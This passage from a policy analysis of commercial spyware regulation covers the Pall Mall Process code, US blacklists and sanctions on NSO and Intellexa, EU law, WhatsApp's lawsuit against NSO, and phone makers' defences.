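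Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, another advocacy group, says better guidelines would not be enough. She wants enforceable law, binding conditions on government purchases, and a guarantee that victims are notified and compensated. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, also calls for a binding framework. Uren (2026), in *Punish the Wicked, Reward the Righteous*, considers voluntary standards "relatively useless without strong government action".

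The French foreign ministry replies that although the Code is voluntary, following it is not optional for a government that has given its word in front of its peers and citizens. This argument is less convincing because those peers and citizens cannot see whether the government has kept its word. Paulus offers a better defense. She agrees that without an accountability mechanism the Code is a declaration of intent with few political consequences. But she thinks many governments, especially those with weaker militaries and intelligence agencies, see commercial hacking tools as important to their security and are unlikely to accept such a mechanism voluntarily.

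Paulus also sees an advantage in keeping the group small. Earlier cyber diplomacy often gathered many states and produced few results, whereas the Process brings together like-minded governments to work on a narrow problem. The group includes the United States, which has influence over the market; countries that host vendors, such as Italy; and countries with serious abuse cases, such as Poland and Greece. A small, like-minded group can agree more easily, but the organizers are also trying to recruit more states, and new members with different interests could make the next text harder to agree on.

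A treaty would face the same problem, since governments that reject a reporting system would presumably reject binding rules too. Khandhadai's proposal on government purchases avoids this problem because any state can write conditions into its own contracts without waiting for Israel, India or anyone else. The Code already suggests something similar, so a state that supports it but hasn't set such conditions can't blame the lack of an international agreement.

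### The Ukrainian study

The most direct claim that the Code isn't working comes from a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), a review by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, reports that the study found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles intrusion tools. The study also found that spyware companies, or technical infrastructure for using their products, were still present in seven supporting states: the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Hungary, Greece and Ireland.

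The second finding doesn't establish the first. The Code does not call for governments to expel spyware companies, and its supporters want a legal market. A state could tighten its licensing, stop buying from the worst vendors and still have several companies on its territory. To test the Code, researchers would need to know which contracts and licenses governments had refused, and much of that is secret. The Tech Accord does not explain the study's method for finding such changes, and the Code was only about a year old. There may therefore be "little evidence" of change because governments did little or because they disclosed little of what they did.

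The study is more useful for showing who is absent. It found that 21 of the 31 largest producers operate outside international regulatory mechanisms, according to dev.ua's *Two-thirds of the largest producers of cyber-espionage tools are outside international control*. Komersant, a Ukrainian news outlet, names Israel, India and Russia as the main gaps. This fits the pattern of absent states, although the figure of 21 depends on which mechanisms are counted. The Tech Accord also cites a forecast that the market will triple by 2033, but this forecast deserves less weight because the market's present size is unknown.

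The study doesn't appear to come from opponents of the Process. Mia Vybranovska, who wrote it, calls for better international oversight, and Pavlo Frolov, a Ukrainian member of parliament, wants Ukraine to join.

Britain and France could answer the study by publishing what each supporter has done. The French Foreign Ministry said in 2025 that the Process would track progress, and the two governments now hold quarterly workshops to help signatories put the Code into practice. At the November 2026 meeting, participants were still discussing how to make the follow-up more concrete.

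## How US measures, EU law and technology companies constrain the market

The Pall Mall Process has no penalties of its own, but some of its participants can pressure vendors in other ways. The United States can cut a company off from American technology and banks. The EU regulates exports of surveillance tools and, since 2025, the use of spyware against journalists. Meta has taken NSO Group to court, and Apple keeps making its phones harder to hack.

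### US blacklists and sanctions

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List because foreign governments had used their spyware against officials, journalists and activists. Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a license. Officials review license applications for these two companies under a "presumption of denial", according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing doesn't stop NSO from selling spyware or Americans from buying shares in a listed company, so American money could still reach Candiru in 2025.

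Three more measures followed under President Biden.

| US measure | Whom it binds | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (NSO and Candiru, 2021) | Anyone supplying American technology to a listed company | Fines, or up to 20 years in prison if the breach is willful |
| Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Federal agencies that want to use commercial spyware | None in the order itself |
| Visa restrictions (2024) | People who misuse spyware or profit from its misuse, and their close relatives | Not applicable: the penalty is losing the right to a US visa |
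| Treasury sanctions on Intellexa (2024) | Americans, and anyone who pays through American banks | Fines, or up to 20 years in prison if the breach is willful |

There is decent evidence that the Entity List hurt NSO. Summer Lee (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cites reporting that the company went into a "financial freefall" after the listing and nearly defaulted on $500 million of debt. In 2025 a group of American investors agreed to buy it for several tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. That is far less than the roughly $500 million NSO had borrowed. But the listing probably doesn't explain the whole collapse, because it came only four months after newspapers around the world published an investigation of Pegasus, and WhatsApp was already suing NSO.

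Treasury sanctions are harsher. They freeze the target's assets under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do almost any business with it, and foreign banks often refuse its business too. In March and September 2024 the Treasury sanctioned companies and seven individuals behind Intellexa. Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers drop after the first round, then recover within months. By December 2025 Google had concluded that Intellexa had evaded the restrictions and was still selling.

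The effect of the visa policy is harder to judge. The State Department said in April 2024 that it was applying the policy to 13 people, but did not name them.

Biden's executive order barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant risks to US security or a significant risk of misuse by a foreign government. Agencies can still use products they judge safe enough, and they can take into account that a vendor has cancelled an abusive customer's contract. This gives vendors a reason to act responsibly, since the US government is a valuable customer. The Code of Practice relies on the same incentive.

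Paragon, the maker of the spyware Graphite, is the best test so far of US purchasing rules. It signed a $2 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in September 2024, and the Biden administration soon put the contract on hold to check whether it complied with the order. A few months later WhatsApp warned about 90 people, including journalists, that Graphite had targeted them, and Paragon stopped supplying its customers in Italy, where several of the targets lived. Nobody outside Paragon knows how much the frozen contract influenced that decision, but purchasing rules should encourage decisions like it.

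### What was left in 2026

The Trump administration revived the ICE contract in 2025. ICE later acknowledged using Graphite, CyberScoop reported. On April 1, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, told Congress that its investigators were using a "specific tool" certified under Executive Order 14093. According to *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response* (2026), a statement from Lee's office, the department gave Congress none of the legal analyses or policy documents it had requested.

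The order was still in force in April 2026, but ICE's own department decides whether ICE complies with it, and Congress can't see the reasoning. In July Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, also asked ICE to explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. In August two other Democrats asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to review all federal hacking. *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans* (Starks, 2026) quotes their complaint that the government publishes annual reports on wiretaps but none on hacking.

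On December 30, 2025, the Treasury removed three of the seven Intellexa-linked individuals from its sanctions list. In a letter published by Senator Bennet's office (2026), five Democratic senators describe the three as a specialist in offshore companies, the true owner of the firm that held Predator's distribution rights, and a top executive. They object that the Treasury acted without first giving Congress the briefing that committee staff from both parties had requested. A US official told reporters at the time that the three had petitioned for removal and shown that they had separated themselves from Intellexa. If they have, delisting them is reasonable, because sanctions are supposed to give people a reason to leave, but the Treasury has not published the evidence.

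NSO hopes for similar treatment. Its new American owners, led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, appointed David Friedman as chairman. Friedman was Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel. Calcalist's *NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover* reports that the company wants to get off the Commerce Department's blacklist, and Friedman has said he expects the administration to be "receptive" to using NSO's technology. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

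One government acting alone can move much faster than a group. The United States blacklisted NSO without needing Israel's consent, whereas the Pall Mall Process took 14 months to produce a code for governments and another 19 to produce guidelines for companies. But a single government can also reverse its decisions quickly. All three delisted people had been under sanctions for less than two years. When the United States lifted the sanctions, it had already joined the Code, whose supporters say they will identify penalties for people who profit from abuses, but the Process gave the other members no way to challenge the delistings.

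Cheaper tools would weaken some of these measures more than others. NSO was vulnerable because it had large debts and an expensive staff. If AI made a company cheap to run, its owners could close it after a listing and register another. Sanctions on individuals are harder to escape this way, so removing even three people from the sanctions list matters. The executive order would remain more effective because it restricts the buyer, whatever the product costs. But like the Pall Mall Process, it doesn't cover tools that an agency builds itself.

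None of these measures was designed for hack-for-hire, but some lawmakers want to use the Entity List against it. Reuters' *US lawmakers call on American government to blacklist three Indian hack-for-hire firms* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators and a Republican representative asked the Commerce Department in September 2026 to add BellTroX, CyberRoot and Appin, now called Sunkissed Organic Farms. (Commerce runs the list, although the headline of *Lawmakers call on Treasury to sanction hackers-for-hire* (Starks, 2026) names the Treasury.) The lawmakers blame Indian firms for more than 15 years of spying on Americans and their lawyers, some of it on behalf of Qatar. The US Justice Department has indicted one operative, but the lawmakers say that the hackers still operate "with impunity".

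According to the letter, which Senator Wyden's office published, a listing would cut the firms off from American software, cloud services and security tools. This would inconvenience a phishing operation, which needs servers and email accounts, but little of what it needs is hard to replace, and a hacker can open an account under a false name.

### EU law and the national-security exception

In March 2022, the European Parliament set up a committee, known as PEGA, to investigate the use of Pegasus and similar spyware. The committee found that the governments of Poland and Hungary had used spyware against critics as part of a wider system of control. It also described abuses in Greece, questioned Spain's surveillance of Catalan separatists, and found that vendors had used Cyprus and Greece as bases for exports. Greece had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar.

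Parliament adopted the committee's recommendations in June 2023. It called for member states to be allowed to keep using spyware only if they met four conditions by the end of that year. They would have to investigate alleged abuses, bring their laws into line with European court rulings, agree to involve the EU police agency Europol in investigations, and withdraw export licenses that broke EU rules. Parliament also wanted a common definition of national security and an EU laboratory to examine victims' phones.

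These were requests, since only the European Commission can propose most EU laws. The Commission replied that national authorities were responsible for investigating abuses. In November 2023 Parliament complained in another resolution that the Commission had not followed up with legislation.

The Commission's caution has a legal basis. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU privacy rules still apply when a government orders a phone company to store or hand over data for national security purposes. But the court also said that those rules don't apply when the state intercepts communications directly, without involving the company, as it does with spyware. A separate EU law protects personal data in police investigations, but it doesn't cover national security.

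The EU has firmer rules on exports. Under its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses), a vendor needs a license to sell listed intrusion tools outside the EU. It also needs a license for unlisted surveillance products if the authorities warn it that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. A vendor that discovers such a risk itself has to report it. Member states decide on the licenses and set their own penalties, so a decision like Greece's on Madagascar remains possible. The regulation also does little to restrict sales between member states, so it would not have kept spyware out of Poland or Hungary.

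AI could open another gap. A tool counts as an unlisted surveillance product only if it is "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so the regulation, like the Industry Guidelines, probably leaves out general-purpose AI models.

The European Media Freedom Act restricts how governments use spyware. Since August 2025 it has barred member states from putting spyware on the devices of journalists, their colleagues and people close to them, except in investigations of serious crime. Even in those investigations, a judge or another independent authority normally has to approve the hacking in advance, and it is allowed only if a less intrusive method would not be enough. The Act sets no fixed fine for governments that break these rules, but journalists can go to a national court and the European Commission can take the government to the EU Court of Justice.

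France and other governments wanted the Act to include an explicit exemption for national security. Parliament had it removed, but the final text still says that member states' responsibilities under the treaties are respected. Governments will probably rely on that line, and the courts will have to decide how much it allows. The Act also does not protect opposition politicians or student activists. Its advantage over export controls is that it applies whether the spyware cost $10 million or an official made it in an afternoon with AI.

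In late 2026 the clearest consequences for anyone in an EU country came from national prosecutors. On December 3, CyberScoop reported that Polish prosecutors had charged nine people in their investigation of Pegasus surveillance. *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026) adds that Tusk accused NSO of having access to the data its Polish customer collected, which NSO has long denied. If Tusk is right, foreigners could see what a Polish agency had collected on Polish citizens, and NSO was in a much better position to notice abuse than it has admitted.

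The EU has some influence over Serbia too, since Serbia wants to join. Members of the European Parliament have called for slowing Serbia's accession because of the spyware found there. Serbia's government may care more about this pressure than about a voluntary code it hasn't signed.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, after Pegasus had targeted about 1,400 of its users. It won in the US courts, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $445,000 for its losses and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that the punitive damages were excessive and cut them to $4 million, as reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). She limited them to nine times the award for losses. Other articles report a total of about $4.4 million, which includes both awards.

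The damages are small for a spyware company. According to trial testimony, NSO's standard price for European governments had been around $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time, so one such sale would more than cover them.

The more important result was an injunction that permanently bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO asked for a stay in November 2025, arguing that American agencies might well use Pegasus and that the injunction could get in their way during a crisis. The injunction's weakness became clear in 2026. In June Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it had stopped new phishing attempts linked to NSO and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt of court. She refused on October 16. (News reports call the request an appeal, but WhatsApp was asking the same judge to enforce her own order.)

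WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associates with NSO's testing. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Meta did not disclose the details of those signs. Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and Hamilton found that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by revealing so little. WhatsApp failed to prove that NSO had violated the injunction, but the ruling doesn't establish that NSO obeyed it.

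In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry, because vendors would learn how to avoid detection. Apple had the same fear when it dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024. The worry is reasonable, but so is the judge's position, since a court can't punish a company on evidence it has no real chance to challenge. A neutral expert who examined the material in secret might satisfy both sides, though NSO would presumably object.

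Even a successful lawsuit constrains only the company it names. WhatsApp needed more than five years to get a verdict against the best-known spyware vendor. If AI made it easy to start such a company, new ones would appear much faster than anyone could sue them.

### Patches and warnings

Companies can patch a flaw without proving who exploited it, and the patch raises costs for every vendor that relied on the flaw, including unknown ones. But because AI speeds up attackers as well as defenders, patching flaws one at a time may not be enough.

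Some protections turn off entire features, so attackers can't exploit any of the flaws in them, however cheaply AI can find those flaws. Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022 for people at high risk, blocks most kinds of message attachments and turns off some complicated web features. The Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that it had not seen one of NSO's zero-click exploits succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode. Lockdown Mode makes a phone less convenient to use, and most people never turn it on.

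Newer iPhones, starting with the iPhone 17 in 2025, also have a defense that needs no action from the user. The phone attaches a secret tag to each piece of memory, and a program that tries to reach a piece with the wrong tag crashes. This makes it much harder to exploit the memory errors that most spyware has depended on. Older iPhones lack this defense, and it doesn't protect against mistakes in a program's logic, which language models seem to be especially good at finding.

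Apple also competes with brokers for the flaws. In October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million for researchers who report a chain of flaws like those used in spyware, and bonuses can more than double that payment. A researcher can now turn down a broker without giving up a large sum. Brokers can raise their offers, but that makes spyware more expensive.

Apple also warns people it believes an attacker has targeted. *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026) reports that Apple sent warnings to users in 99 countries in October 2026, bringing the total since the program began to more than 150 countries. The word "infections" in the headline slightly overstates what is known, because Apple describes the recipients as "targeted users", and an attack can fail. Apple's figure of 99 isn't comparable with the NCSC's estimate that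 around 100 countries have bought spyware, because Apple counts the countries where targets are, and one government can hack people in a dozen countries.

Apple doesn't tell recipients who attacked them, so its warnings don't directly penalize the attackers. But they lead people to groups such as Access Now and The Citizen Lab, which can examine their phones. The Serbian investigation began this way. John Scott-Railton of The Citizen Lab cautions that people who receive no warning may still have spyware on their phones.

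The companies have commercial reasons to do this. Apple sells iPhones partly on their privacy, and Meta needs people to trust WhatsApp with their messages. The companies' interests mostly match those of the victims, but they diverge on old phones, which become less profitable to protect, and on openness, because a company that explains how it catches spyware helps its opponents and may embarrass itself.

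Many technology companies oppose the market itself. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which has more than 155 member companies, includes "no offense" among its founding principles. In its comments on the draft Code, it argued that the trade rewards people for exploiting flaws they should report. The governments in the Pall Mall Process object less strongly, since they want a legal market with better behavior. The Accord's requests were fairly modest, and like the Process, it can't force anyone to follow them. It asked for independent oversight bodies with technical experts on their staff, protection for whistleblowers, a way to notify victims, and a shared method for working out who was behind an attack. A shared method might have helped WhatsApp in court, since the judge would not have had to rely on one company's private list of signs.

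The companies have less power over hack-for-hire. When someone is tricked into typing a password into a fake login page, there is no flaw for Apple or Google to patch. Email providers can filter the messages and close the hackers' accounts, and AI companies can ban the users they catch, but they have to keep doing so because new accounts cost almost nothing. Passkeys are a better defense. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's device and works only on the real website, so a fake login page can't capture it, however convincing the page or the AI-written email that leads to it. But many accounts with passkeys still accept a password, which hackers can target instead.
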